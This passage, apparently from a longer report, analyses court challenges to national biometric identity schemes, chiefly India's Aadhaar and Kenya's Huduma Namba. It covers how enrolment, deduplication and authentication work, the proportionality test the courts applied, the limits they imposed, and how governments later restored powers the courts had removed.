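# Court challenges to national biometric identity schemes and what they show about checking AI-enabled state power

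## How national biometric identity schemes work and how they can be challenged

A national biometric identity scheme is a state system that registers residents by body measurements, such as fingerprints, iris scans or face images, and gives each a number or a card. Many states have built one since about 2010. The largest is India's Aadhaar. India's state auditor, the CAG, counted more than 1.29 billion Aadhaar cards by March 2021 (*Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*).

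Opponents have challenged these schemes in courts in India, Kenya, Jamaica, Mauritius, Mexico, the United States and Europe, usually arguing that the state takes more personal data than it needs or guards the data badly. Some have won, but the effect of a win depends on exactly what the judges forbade and on whether the government restores the same power through a new law, rule or decree (re-enactment). The disputes also bear on artificial intelligence because machine learning now does much of the face and fingerprint matching, and a government with a searchable photograph of every adult already has much of what it needs to recognise people in the street.

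### From enrolment to the log

A farm labourer in India who wants an Aadhaar number must first enrol, which means giving her biometric and personal data for the register. She brings whatever papers she has to an enrolment centre. If she has none, an approved "introducer", such as a teacher or a postal worker, can vouch for her, according to the World Bank's *Proofing identity claims*, a guide for officials who build identity systems. An operator types in her name, address and date of birth, photographs her face and scans her fingers and irises.

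The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the scheme, and its *Aadhaar generation & issue* describes what happens after a person gives their data at an enrolment centre. Software at the centre encrypts the person's data and scanned documents into a single packet and uploads it to a central database, a single store of biometric records that the state can search. UIDAI says it also keeps the original packet "forever" in a separate archive. Anyone who asks a court to order the data deleted therefore has to consider the archive as well as the working database.

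UIDAI then checks for duplicates. A filter looks for earlier applications with identical personal details, and staff check the photograph for gross errors. Matching software then compares her biometrics with all those already in the database. According to UIDAI, three suppliers' systems do this work, and each receives her biometrics under a reference number, without her name. In February 2026 the agency was also rolling out its own matching software for fingerprints, faces and irises (Biometric Update, *UIDAI rolls out home-grown biometric deduplication platform, ID document verification*, 2026). If the software finds a match, a human reviewer decides whether she enrolled before or only resembles someone who did. If there is no duplicate, her number arrives by post.

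The search misses some duplicates. The CAG of India found that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019, and that some residents had received numbers tied to another person's biometrics. The cancellations amount to only about four in every 10,000 numbers, but they don't include duplicates that nobody noticed.

Months later the labourer collects subsidised grain. A reader in the shop scans her finger, and the system compares the scan only with the record filed under her number, a one-to-one check also called authentication. The comparison produces a similarity score (Dunstone, *A Primer on Biometrics for ID Systems*, 2022), and the system accepts her if the score exceeds a threshold its operators have chosen. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also turns away more rightful holders. Manual work wears down fingerprints, so she is more likely to be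 refused than an office worker. If the system refuses her and the shop has no other way to confirm who she is, she gets no grain.

A one-to-one check does not need a central database, because the reference record can be stored on a card or a phone. India now allows a version of this under UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025* (2025), which let an organisation compare a live picture of someone's face with the photograph in that person's Aadhaar app.

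Each check through the central system creates a log entry, which typically records the number checked, the organisation that requested the check, the time and the result. Over several years, these entries can show where a person banks, when they bought a SIM card and how often they collect their rations. India's 2016 regulations provided for archiving the logs for five years, but in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled out keeping them beyond six months, as the CAG of India records. Offline checks can also leave records, since the 2025 regulations refer to verification logs that the checking organisation must preserve.

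### Why a search for duplicates can also identify a stranger

In a one-to-many search, software compares a new image with every record in a database, scores each pair for similarity and returns the highest-scoring candidates above a threshold, up to a set number. When someone applies to enrol, the operator runs this search on the applicant's image to check that they are not already in the database. A police officer can run the same search on a photograph of an unknown person to try to identify them.

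The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, uses the terms "investigation" and "identification" for the same search run with different thresholds. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the threshold, T, is the minimum similarity score a face must have for the software to return it. The search counts as "investigation" when T is zero, so that the software returns the nearest faces however poor the resemblance, and as "identification" when T is above zero.

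Function creep is the use of data for purposes other than the one for which they were collected. Dunstone gives the example of a system built to find duplicates that is later used to match faces from social media or closed-circuit television. Such matching is difficult in practice because street images are worse than enrolment photographs and large searches turn up more chance resemblances. A camera can take a usable face image without the person's knowledge, while a covert iris scan is much harder, so a scheme that stores faces is easier to use for surveillance than one that stores only irises.

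A court cannot forbid one-to-many searches outright without also preventing the scheme from detecting duplicates, so it has to regulate who may search and for what purpose. Outsiders will struggle to see whether officials obey these rules, because permitted and forbidden searches use the same software and records.

### What supporters and opponents argue

Supporters argue that these schemes give identification to people who have none. There are about 800 million such people, down from 850 million in 2021 and a billion in 2017, according to Eichholtzer's World Bank slides from March 2026. Identification helps people get health care, bank accounts, SIM cards and the vote, and women are disproportionately likely to lack it, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026). Governments also argue that the schemes reduce fraud, because people who cannot enrol twice cannot draw the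 same benefit twice. UIDAI's *Features of Aadhaar* stresses that the Indian number works anywhere in the country, which helps people who move between states. The World Bank reports that Aadhaar was the first reliable identification for many poor Indians.

These benefits are real, but the figure of 800 million is a much stronger argument for registration in general than for biometrics. Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity* notes that many of the 800 million are children whose births nobody registered. Those children need a working birth register, and UIDAI takes no biometrics from children under five. *DNA and GPS Coordinates, Please*, Agathis's law journal article on Kenya, distinguishes legal identity, which ties a person to rights, from "economic" identity, which establishes that a customer is unique and approves a transaction. Aadhaar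 is the standard example of economic identity. It does not prove nationality, and the World Bank credits that choice with making enrolment faster and cheaper.

Opponents worry first about exclusion. Dunstone cites 4.5 million records from the UN refugee agency's operations in 26 countries, where 9 percent of the people enrolled could not give four good fingerprints and 14 percent could not give usable scans of both irises. Taking both kinds of scan cut the failures considerably. Refugees in field conditions are hard to scan, so the rates elsewhere may well be lower, but even a 1 percent failure rate in a large country could still leave a great many people without rations.

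Profiling is the older fear. Agathis points to the role of registration and identification in the Nazi and Rwandan genocides, neither of which needed biometrics. The danger came from recording people's details, above all their ethnicity or religion, and biometrics add to it by making it harder to live under another name. Biometric data can also be stolen. Bueermann and Fanti, in *Why a ruling on digital ID by Kenya's High Court has global implications*, observe that a thief may be able to impersonate the victim indefinitely, since people can't change their fingerprints as they would a password.

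### The proportionality test

Privacy is rarely an absolute right, so courts have to decide when the state may limit it. Most courts in these disputes use some form of the proportionality test. India's version covers legality, necessity and proportionality, according to the organisation Nationality for All. Other courts divide the steps differently, but the full test has five questions.

In a hypothetical case, a country subsidises heating fuel for pensioners, and an audit finds that 2 percent of the money goes to people who claimed twice. The government orders every adult to enrol ten fingerprints in a central database, which the police may also search.

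1. Does the measure have a basis in law? If the only basis is a minister's circular, the scheme fails here.
2. Is the aim legitimate? Stopping double payments plainly is, and governments seldom lose on this point.
3. Is the measure suitable, in the sense that it advances the aim? Fingerprints expose a pensioner who enrols twice. They do nothing about one who lies about income.
4. Is it necessary, or would something milder work about as well? The state could enrol pensioners only, or compare claims with the pension register it already has. Storing the prints on each pensioner's card would be milder still, but a card cannot reveal that its holder has a second card under another name.
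5. Does it cost more than it gains? Suppose the scheme saves the 2 percent and leaves 3 percent of pensioners without fuel because readers reject their worn fingers. The government could then lose on balance even if it had won every earlier point.

A court might accept fingerprinting pensioners here but reject enrolling everyone else and giving the police access, which has nothing to do with fuel. The Supreme Court of Jamaica relied on the same principle in *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), that a law can have a constitutional objective and still pursue it by unconstitutional means.

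Courts can apply this test to similar schemes and reach opposite results. Much depends on how the judges describe the scheme's aim. A card is a serious alternative to a central database if the aim is to stop impersonation, but hardly an alternative if the aim is to stop double enrolment. The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A government that must show that no milder measure would do will lose if it has little evidence, but it may win with the same evidence if the claimant has to prove that a milder measure exists.

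### What a court can order

A judge who finds fault with a scheme, or suspects one, can choose among several orders.

- An interim order is temporary and holds until the court decides the case. Kenyan lawyers call it a conservatory order and Mexican lawyers a suspension. It can stop enrolment before there is a database to argue about, but a court can also lift it quickly. In 2024 Kenya's High Court set aside the order against the third version of that country's scheme, as Agathis recounts.
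- The court can require the state to assess the risks first, usually through a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the dangers of a data system. Kenya's High Court ruled against an earlier version in 2021 because the government had not clearly documented the privacy risks or planned for them, Bueermann and Fanti write. An order of this type delays a scheme, and the state may go on once it has done the study.
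- Reading down keeps a law in force by giving it a narrower meaning than its words allow.
- Striking out a clause removes one power and leaves the rest. India's Supreme Court did this to section 57 of the Aadhaar Act, which had let companies and individuals use the system to authenticate people.
- A court can strike down the whole Act, especially where the bad clauses are too entangled with the good ones to cut out. Jamaica's did so in 2019, as Bar and Bench's *The Afterlife of the Aadhaar Dissent* reports.
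- Deletion of data reaches what the state has already collected. A government that has lost a clause can restore it by amendment and use the old records, whereas one that has truly deleted them must enrol everybody again.

Courts are one kind of institutional check, meaning a body that can stop or limit a state programme. A parliament can refuse to pass a scheme's law or repeal it later. A data protection regulator can order an agency to stop processing data. Voters can reject a scheme in a referendum or elect a party that has promised to end it. A supplier can decline the work or come under legal pressure at home. Agathis describes how one French and two Kenyan organisations used a French corporate vigilance law against IDEMIA, which supplied Kenya's scheme, and obtained mediation and a revised company plan on human rights risks.

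### What "precedent" means in these disputes

A binding precedent is a ruling that other courts in the same legal system must follow. The Privy Council in London is the final court of appeal for Mauritius, so its decision on the Mauritian identity card, in an appeal it heard in 2016, binds Mauritian judges.

Persuasive authority is a ruling that a court may adopt because it finds the reasoning good, and it can include a dissent. One of the Jamaican judges expressly adopted an Indian judge's criticisms of Aadhaar, as quoted in The Quint's *Jamaica SC follows Aadhaar dissent to strike down its identification system*. The Indian judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, had been outvoted four to one.

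Supranational courts such as the European Union's Court of Justice bind judges in many countries. Otherwise, a ruling on an identity scheme can have influence abroad only as persuasive authority or as a practical lesson. The practical lesson comes from what happened after the ruling, including whether enrolment stopped, whether officials deleted anything, and whether the scheme came back under a new name. No judge has to cite this lesson, and it may be discouraging even when the judgment was well reasoned.

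## India: the Supreme Court upholds Aadhaar with limits

India's government created UIDAI by administrative resolution in January 2009 and began enrolling people without a statute authorizing the scheme. K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, petitioned the Supreme Court against it in 2012. Parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until March 2016, and the court decided Puttaswamy's case in September 2018. By then UIDAI was checking each new applicant against the records of 1.2 billion people.

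### Interim orders that left enrolment running

The court issued interim orders in the meantime. The main ones appear in the judgment that closed the case, the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018). In September 2013 two judges ordered that nobody should suffer for lack of an Aadhaar card, even if officials had issued circulars requiring one. In March 2014 the court barred UIDAI from giving anyone's biometrics to another agency without that person's written consent. UIDAI had appealed after a High Court hearing a criminal case ordered it to hand over biometric data. In March 2015 the judges reminded the central and state governments of the 2013 order because some officials were still insisting on the card. That August they told the government to announce on radio and television that the card was voluntary, and limited its use to subsidised food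 and cooking fuel. Two months later a larger bench also allowed its use for pensions, a programme of bank accounts for the poor and the employees' provident fund.

These orders limited what officials could demand, but none stopped enrolment. The October 2015 order gave people more reasons to sign up.

Section 7 of the 2016 Act then allowed a government to require Aadhaar from anyone claiming a subsidy, benefit or service paid for out of the Consolidated Fund, the state's main account. Ministries applied the section to about 139 of these. The petitioners complained that this broke the interim orders, and the majority replied in 2018 that the orders predated the Act. The delay also helped the government keep the enrolments made before 2016, when no statute governed the data. The petitioners asked the court to void them, but the majority refused, partly because everyone who had enrolled in those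 years would have had to enrol again.

### The privacy ruling of 2017

The case was delayed partly because the government argued early on that Indians had no constitutional right to privacy. It relied on a 1950s judgment by eight judges. Smaller benches had later recognised such a right, but the government said they had no authority to depart from the older ruling. The question therefore went from three judges to five and then to nine.

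The nine judges ruled on 24 August 2017. Their 547-page judgment was unanimous, according to Tomlinson (2017), in *Case Law, India*. They all signed a one-page order, quoted by the American digital rights group EFF, that recognised privacy as part of the right to life and personal liberty and of the other freedoms the constitution guarantees. The state may limit privacy only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means.

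The nine judges did not decide whether Aadhaar met those conditions. They did remark, as the Supreme Court of India recalled a year later, that a state may have good reason to collect data to keep money meant for the poor from going to people who are not entitled to it. Although the government had failed to persuade the judges that there was no right to privacy, it could cite this remark when defending Aadhaar.

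### How the majority applied the proportionality test

Five judges decided the Aadhaar case itself on 26 September 2018. A.K. Sikri wrote for three of them, Ashok Bhushan agreed in a separate opinion, and D.Y. Chandrachud dissented. Sikri applied the steps of the test in order.

The scheme had a basis in law because Parliament had passed the 2016 Act. To cover the seven years before the Act, the majority relied on section 59, which treats whatever the government had done under its 2009 resolution as valid all along. People who had enrolled before the Act and now refused consent could leave the scheme, but anyone who needed a subsidy would still need an Aadhaar number.

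The judges readily accepted the government's aim of getting welfare money to the right people. Welfare schemes cost about 3 percent of GDP, officials could not reliably tell who was entitled to benefits, and the petitioners did not seriously dispute that this was the government's aim.

On suitability, the majority pointed to duplicate and bogus ration cards and to people who collected the same benefit several times under different names. One person can hold several ration cards or tax numbers, but a search of the whole database should stop anyone from getting a second Aadhaar number. The judges added that the scheme had already curbed these abuses "to a great extent", but cited no measurement at that point in the opinion.

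The majority dealt with the necessity of section 7 in a single paragraph. It held that, given past abuses, no milder measure would achieve the same purpose, and that the petitioners had been unable to suggest one when the judges repeatedly asked. This put the burden on the challengers, although elsewhere in the same judgment the majority put it on the state. It struck down a 2017 rule that required every bank customer to link their account to Aadhaar or lose the use of it, because banks already had other ways to identify customers and the government had not shown why those were inadequate. The judges dismissed the government's references to black money as a "ritualistic incantation". If the majority had applied the same test to section 7, the government would have had to explain why measures such as better ration lists or audits of shops could not have stopped much of the fraud, which it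 might have been able to do.

In the last step, the majority weighed the loss of privacy against the right to food, shelter and work, which Indian courts treat as part of the right to life. The government had argued that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in a name, an address or a fingerprint, which people give away all the time. The majority disagreed because the state was collecting and storing the data, but it called the intrusion minimal, since the enrolment form leaves out religion, caste, income and medical history, and people already use fingerprints to unlock phones and get passports. The majority thought a poor person, who holds both rights, gained far more dignity from a reliable ration than she lost by giving her fingerprints.

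That reasoning is attractive if she can get the ration only by giving her fingerprints, but much weaker if she was entitled to the ration anyway. The court's balancing therefore depends heavily on its thinly supported finding about necessity.

### The evidence on surveillance

The petitioners' largest claim was that Aadhaar would let the state track people throughout their lives, because every identity check leaves a record and the records are gathered in one place. The majority rejected this claim, drawing much of its technical reasoning from a slide presentation that Ajay Bhushan Pandey, UIDAI's chief executive, gave in court. He told the judges that UIDAI does not learn the purpose, location or details of any transaction, that the information stays in separate silos which the law forbids anyone to merge, and that an organisation requesting a check receives only a yes or a no. The majority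 concluded that it would be very difficult to profile anyone from the central database. The People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others* quotes the majority as saying that the threat of real-time surveillance "may be far-fetched".

Lawyers for the petitioners then questioned Pandey, and the Supreme Court of India printed his answers. They qualify the slides a good deal.

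UIDAI offered two services, and only one of them was limited to a yes-or-no answer. The other, called e-KYC (for "know your customer"), sent the requesting organisation the person's name, address, photograph and other personal details. The government had told phone companies to use e-KYC when they re-checked their subscribers.

Pandey said that UIDAI receives no GPS position or internet address. It does receive codes for the organisation and the device that took the scan. If the device is fixed in a grain shop, anyone who knows where it is installed can identify the shop from the code. However, UIDAI told the court that it could not break down failed checks by state because it did not track where they took place, which suggests that it was not using the codes to work out locations in 2018.

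UIDAI does not record the purpose of a check, and section 32(3) of the Act forbids it to. But the name of the organisation requesting the check often reveals the purpose. Pandey also acknowledged that banks and phone companies may store further details of each check for their own security.

The silos were separate mainly because the law required it. Each organisation holds the same 12-digit number for the same person, which is what one needs to join two databases. The majority's finding therefore fairly described the rules then in force and how UIDAI had configured the system, but it did not show that the system was incapable of surveillance. A later government could change both the rules and the configuration without re-enrolling anyone.

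### What the majority struck out or narrowed

The majority upheld the Act but cut back a number of powers. The main ones were these.

| Power | What it allowed | What the majority did |
|---|---|---|
| Section 57 | Any company or person could use Aadhaar to identify people, even under a mere contract | Struck out private use based on a contract; any other use must have a law behind it |
| Section 33(2) | A joint secretary, a senior civil servant, could order disclosure for national security | Struck it out, but invited a new clause with a higher officer and preferably a High Court judge |
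| Section 33(1) | A district judge could order disclosure | Read it down: the person must get a hearing and can appeal |
| Regulation 27 | UIDAI could archive records of checks for five years after an initial six months | Struck out the archive |
| Regulation 26 | UIDAI could keep metadata about each check | Rejected the wording and told UIDAI to redraft it |
| Money-laundering rule 9 | Banks had to block accounts that customers had not linked to Aadhaar | Held it disproportionate |
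| Telecom circular of March 2017 | Phone companies had to re-check every subscriber through Aadhaar | Quashed it because no law supported it and it was disproportionate |
| Section 7 | Governments could demand Aadhaar for benefits | Upheld it for welfare paid from the Consolidated Fund, but not for school admission, entrance exams or pensions that people have earned |

The ruling let children who had enrolled with their parents' consent leave the scheme at 18. India Legal's *Aadhaar verdict* records that the majority also wanted victims of misuse to be able to start a prosecution, which under section 47 only UIDAI could do, and that it urged the government to pass a strong data protection law. The majority kept the requirement to link Aadhaar to taxpayer identification numbers.

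These limits were not equally strong. The majority found it disproportionate to make people link their phones or bank accounts to Aadhaar. An Act of Parliament could give the phone circular the legal basis it lacked, but a statute that restored either duty would still have to pass the proportionality test. The ruling on section 57 was ambiguous about whether Parliament could pass a statute letting private companies use Aadhaar again. The majority objected that a contract is not a law, which suggests that a statute would be enough. It also objected that companies could exploit people's data commercially, which suggests that even a statute would not be allowed. The government read the ruling as allowing a statute.

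### Justice Chandrachud's dissent

Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act, first because of how Parliament had passed it. The upper house can suggest changes to a "money bill", one that deals only with taxes, public spending and matters incidental to them, but cannot block it. The Speaker of the lower house had certified the Aadhaar bill as a money bill when the governing party had no majority in the upper house.

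The majority accepted the Speaker's certificate that the Act was a money bill. It held that section 7, which concerned spending from the Consolidated Fund, was the core of the Act and that everything else was incidental. It had also just struck down the part of section 57, the widest clause, that allowed private use. Chandrachud, dissenting, answered that section 7 attaches a condition to benefits the state pays for under other laws and does not itself authorise spending. The rest of the Act, he said, sets up an agency, creates criminal offences and regulates a database that could serve any purpose. He reasoned that because the constitution requires a money bill to contain *only* provisions of the listed kinds, a court cannot save one by cutting out the provisions that don't belong.

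Chandrachud seems to have had the stronger argument. The majority's method lets a government attach almost any regulatory scheme to a clause about spending. And when the Court narrowed section 57 in 2018, it could not change the bill that the upper house had been unable to stop in 2016.

On the substance, he accepted that the aim was legitimate but found that the state had not proved that nothing milder would work. He feared that a number stored in every database would allow the databases to be linked, and he thought that the log of identity checks could reveal where a person had been over five years. He objected that UIDAI ran the scheme, investigated breaches and handled complaints with no independent regulator above it. He also objected that a foreign company owned the software that searched for duplicates, while UIDAI held only a licence. Finally, he blamed the government for ignoring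 the interim orders, which he said it should have asked the court to change once the Act had passed.

He would have ordered phone companies to delete their Aadhaar data at once. He would also have ordered UIDAI to freeze the central database for a year and then destroy it, unless Parliament had by then passed a new law that met his objections. No other judge joined his dissent, but Jamaica's Supreme Court drew on it in 2019.

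### Exclusion and the Jharkhand trial

The petitioners also argued that failed scans were depriving poor people of their rations. UIDAI claimed that its biometrics were 99.76 percent accurate, but the petitioners calculated that the remaining failures would affect about 2.76 million people. The majority replied that abandoning Aadhaar would make the other 99.76 percent suffer, and that a programme for hundreds of millions could not be "crucified on the unproven plea of exclusion of some". Researchers and charities had submitted field studies of people who had lost benefits, but the government disputed them, and the majority declined to overturn an Act of Parliament on untested evidence.

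Yet the same judgment contains much worse figures from UIDAI. When asked for national failure rates, UIDAI reported that fingerprint authentication had failed for 37 million of the 616 million people who had tried it, or 6 percent, and that iris scans had failed for 8.5 percent of about 11 million. Its own 2012 pilot, with 5,833 residents, had suggested that iris scans would work for more than 99 percent of people. UIDAI did not explain whether someone who failed once and then succeeded counted as a failure, so the true number of people shut out may be far smaller than 37 million. It also insisted that a failed scan is not a refusal, because the shop must offer another way to prove identity. The Attorney General assured the court that no deserving person would go without, and the majority relied on that assurance.

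Only fieldwork can establish whether shops in fact offered another way. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, reports one such study, a randomised trial in the eastern state of Jharkhand. The state government was about to require fingerprint checks in its ration shops and agreed to have the areas that went first chosen at random. The researchers assigned 132 sub-districts, with some 15 million beneficiaries in total, to an early group of 87 and a late group of 45. They then surveyed households in both groups about what they had received and compared the answers with what the government had sent to the shops.

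The check alone did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that the government paid for but households never got. Collecting rations took the average household slightly more trips and time. For most people the amount of food hardly changed, but the value of rations fell by about 10 percent in the roughly one quarter of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the trial began.

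In a second reform, in 2017, the state began using the shops' electronic records to calculate how much grain each shopkeeper should still have in stock, and deducted that amount from the next month's delivery. Leakage now fell sharply, but so did the amount of food reaching households, because some shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain passed the shortage on to their customers. The researchers estimated that between a fifth and a third of the government's savings came out of real beneficiaries' rations. This evidence is weaker than the randomised part of the study because it compares periods before and after the change. The state dropped the practice after a few months of complaints.

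The trial found that exclusion was real but far from general, and that it fell on people who had not managed to get their papers in order. Its result on leakage is awkward for the 2018 judgment. The majority had found biometric checks suitable and necessary because they would stop theft from the ration system, but in Jharkhand the checks alone had no measurable effect on theft. A likely reason is that much of the theft did not involve false identities. A shopkeeper can scan a genuine customer's finger, record 25 kilograms and hand over 22. The savings came from better stock-keeping. The trial covered only one state in one year, and UIDAI might fairly reply that the stock-keeping used data from the checks. Still, a stricter review of necessity would have called for this evidence, and the court decided without it.

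### How private use returned

In March 2019, about five months after the ruling, the government issued an emergency decree letting companies use Aadhaar again. Parliament replaced it that July with the Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act. The amendment deleted section 57, which appeared to comply with the ruling, but it also gave companies other ways to use Aadhaar. Banks and phone companies may again use it to identify customers, provided the customer agrees and can choose another document instead. Any other organisation may carry out Aadhaar checks if UIDAI is satisfied with its security and either an Act of Parliament allows it or the government prescribes the purpose "in the interest of State".

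The government defended the amendment on grounds of convenience. People had grown used to opening an account or buying a SIM card with a fingerprint in a few minutes, and the amendment let them keep doing so by choice. The argument has some force, because the majority had found compulsion disproportionate, and nobody now loses a bank account for refusing Aadhaar. The law keeps that limit, but people may not feel free to refuse at a shop counter, where the fingerprint takes two minutes and the paper form takes two days.

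The power to prescribe further purposes proved the more important route. In 2020 the government used it to make rules under which government bodies could apply to use Aadhaar. On 31 January 2025 it amended the rules to let private organisations apply too, for services that promote "ease of living" or give residents better access to services. It gave online shopping, travel, hotels and health care as examples. A company now submits its proposal to the ministry responsible for its field, UIDAI examines it, and the central government decides, without a vote in Parliament on the individual use.

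This re-enacts what the court removed, in altered form. Under the old section 57, a company needed only a contract with its customer. Now it needs official approval, which the government can refuse or attach conditions to. But the majority had worried about the commercial exploitation of people's data, and an approved hotel chain can learn just as much about its guests as it could under a contract.

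The petitioners meanwhile asked the court to reconsider its 2018 judgment. Their case was strengthened in November 2019, when another five-judge bench, hearing a case about tribunals, doubted the majority's reasoning on money bills and referred the question to a larger bench. The court nevertheless dismissed the petitions in January 2021 by four votes to one. Chandrachud, again the lone dissenter, thought the court should at least have waited for the larger bench's decision. Otherwise, it might refuse to reconsider the judgment and later reject the reasoning it had used to uphold the Aadhaar Act.

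### Security disclosure, logs and data protection

The 2019 amendment adopted half of the court's advice on national security disclosures. It raised the rank of the official who can order disclosure from joint secretary to secretary, the highest civil service rank, but did not require a judge to take part. The majority had said only that a judge "should" take part, in a passage that invited Parliament to write a new clause, and Parliament evidently treated this as optional. In ordinary cases the protection became stronger than the court had asked for, because only a High Court judge can now order disclosure, after hearing the person concerned. Victims can also bring a criminal complaint themselves.

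The six-month limit on keeping logs remained in force, but only for UIDAI. The 2018 order struck out only regulation 27, which governed the agency's own records, and UIDAI's 2021 regulations kept the limit for those records. A separate regulation allowed the banks, shops and departments that request the checks to hold their logs for two years and archive them for five more. The 2021 regulations left this largely unchanged. A person's bank may well still have logs that reveal where the person was four years ago, although UIDAI should no longer have them.

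Parliament took five years to pass the data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of August 2023. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, and the main duties begin eighteen months later, in May 2027. The Act changes less for Aadhaar than the majority probably hoped. The state may process people's data to provide subsidies and benefits without asking for fresh consent. The central government can also exempt any of its agencies from the Act by notification, on grounds such as security and public order, and it says these exemptions are necessary for policing and defence. It also appoints the members of the board that enforces the law. The Act leaves Chandrachud's complaint about the lack of an independent regulator mostly unanswered.

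### Cooking gas, October 2026

On 1 October 2026 India began requiring households that buy subsidised cooking gas to complete a biometric Aadhaar check, under a rule the government had announced twelve days earlier, as IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026) reported. The petroleum ministry said it wants to remove duplicate and ineligible connections and to stop dealers and others from diverting subsidised household cylinders to restaurants and factories, according to Prokerala's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). Customers need to do the check only once, with the delivery worker, in a showroom or through the gas company's phone app. A household that refuses can still buy gas at the market price.

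Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026) reports that 89.9 percent of 274.3 million household customers had already passed the check by 19 September. Of the roughly 28 million who had not, some will be second connections or people who have moved away, whose connections the ministry hopes to remove, and others will be people whose fingerprints don't scan.

Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, doubts how voluntary the scheme remains. That is a fair description of daily life, but the rule probably does not breach the judgment. The majority said in 2018 that enrolment becomes compulsory in effect for anyone who wants a subsidy, and cooking gas was one of the two uses the court had already allowed in August 2015. A challenger would do better to ask whether the discount comes out of the Consolidated Fund, as section 7 requires,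 or whether the gas companies bear part of it. The promise of another way to prove identity after a failed scan also applies here, and the 28 million will be a test of it.

### Face authentication and the facts of 2018

Pandey told the court in 2018 that UIDAI was about to introduce face authentication, and that it would serve only as a second factor alongside a fingerprint, an iris scan or a one-time code. Since late 2021, however, pensioners have been able to use face authentication alone, on an ordinary phone, to prove that they are still alive and entitled to payment, and other programmes have followed. UIDAI announced in August 2025 that total face checks had passed two billion, double the January total. The gas companies' apps rely on the phone's camera in the same way.

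Face checks help labourers with worn fingertips and old people who cannot travel to an office, whom the petitioners said the scheme was shutting out. But they also shift everyday use of Aadhaar to the biometric that Indian law protects least. The Act defines fingerprints and iris scans, but not photographs, as "core biometric information", which UIDAI may not share with anyone for any reason. UIDAI already sends photographs to organisations that use e-KYC, and a High Court judge can order their disclosure.

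Several technical facts the majority relied on still hold. Section 32(3) still bars UIDAI from recording the purpose of an authentication. An ordinary authentication is still a one-to-one check, and the majority did not approve searching the database for a face captured in public. One of Chandrachud's complaints is also losing force because UIDAI is replacing foreign matching software with its own.

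The majority was also reassured that certified readers sign and encrypt each scan inside the device, but a face check runs through an app on a phone that the user or a delivery worker owns. More organisations have been allowed to ask for checks since January 2025, so the same person's Aadhaar number appears in more separate logs. The 2025 regulations also allow offline face checks that bypass UIDAI, which leaves the central agency with less to log. With these checks, hotels, offices and event organisers can routinely ask to match a person's face with an official photograph, which none of the judges had to consider in 2018.

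## Kenya: repeated court halts and a third version of the scheme

Kenyan judges have been quicker than India's to stop a national biometric identity scheme. Between January 2020 and July 2024, the High Court told the government four times to stop or wait. Even so, in 2026 the government is printing around 300,000 cards a month for a successor scheme.

Kenya's digital identity scheme grew out of its elections. Agathis recounts that after the violence that followed the 2007 vote, Kenya turned to biometric voter registration to restore trust in the count. The equipment fell short in 2013, and a newer system, KIEMS, became part of the dispute over the 2017 presidential election, which the Supreme Court annulled. Agathis counts KIEMS as the first version of the scheme, Huduma Namba as the second and today's Maisha Namba as the third.

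### The 2018 amendment

In November 2018 the National Assembly passed a law that amended many statutes at once. One amendment created the National Integrated Identity Management System (NIIMS), a register of every citizen and registered foreigner, each of whom would receive a number called Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the High Court of Kenya's judgment in the first challenge, reproduces the text. The amendment defined biometrics to include fingerprints, irises, hand and earlobe shape, voice and DNA, and it let officials record people's GPS coordinates.

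Three organisations sued: the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority long refused identity papers; the Kenya Human Rights Commission, a private group; and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state body. In April 2019 the court issued interim orders that "partially permitted" the project (Mutung'u and Satar, 2020, *Huduma Namba Judgement Summary*). The government could keep enrolling people but could not collect DNA or make enrolment compulsory. Officials had begun a nationwide enrolment drive in March, and by the time the judges ruled, the state held the biometrics of millions of people.

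### What the judges decided in January 2020

The petitioners lost on more points than they won. The three judges found that the public had enough time to comment, because the government published the bill in April 2018 and the committee hearings ran into June. They accepted the use of an omnibus law and held that the Senate did not need to vote on it.

On privacy, the judges held that biometric data was necessary for the purposes the amendment listed, and that the benefits the government described were in the public interest. This reasoning is close to circular, because the listed purposes were to build one register and verify people against it, and fingerprints are bound to look necessary for that. The judges might have asked for more justification if they had started from a narrower aim, such as paying welfare to the right person.

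The petitioners also brought an expert, Anand Venkatanarayanan, who had given evidence against Aadhaar in India. He said that NIIMS was functionally similar to Aadhaar and would fail in similar ways. He argued that a strict matching threshold lets someone enrol again years later, because bodies change with age, while a loose one rejects newcomers as duplicates. The judges did not rule on whether a central database was the wrong design. They said that every biometric system, centralised or not, needs strong security rules, and that those rules belonged in regulations.

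The government lost its power to collect DNA and GPS coordinates. The judges called this collection "intrusive and unnecessary" and struck out the two subsections that required it. But they declared it unconstitutional only to the extent that no specific law authorised it, so Parliament can still authorise it through a statute that contains safeguards. The ruling also changed little in practice, because the government had already said that it would collect neither.

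The third order, which mattered more, allowed the government to proceed "only on condition that an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework" came first. Parliament had passed a Data Protection Act in November 2019, after the hearing ended, and the judges had called the parties back to discuss it. They thought the Act sound in principle, but it did not yet have regulations or a Data Commissioner to enforce it. It also did not define a child, although NIIMS applied to children. No regulations governed the security of NIIMS itself, and the government gave no good reason for this.

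This order was flawed because nobody had to certify when the framework had become comprehensive. The government made regulations on civil registration in 2020, and the first Data Commissioner took office on 16 November that year. Two days later the interior minister announced the rollout of the Huduma card.

### Section 31 and the Huduma card

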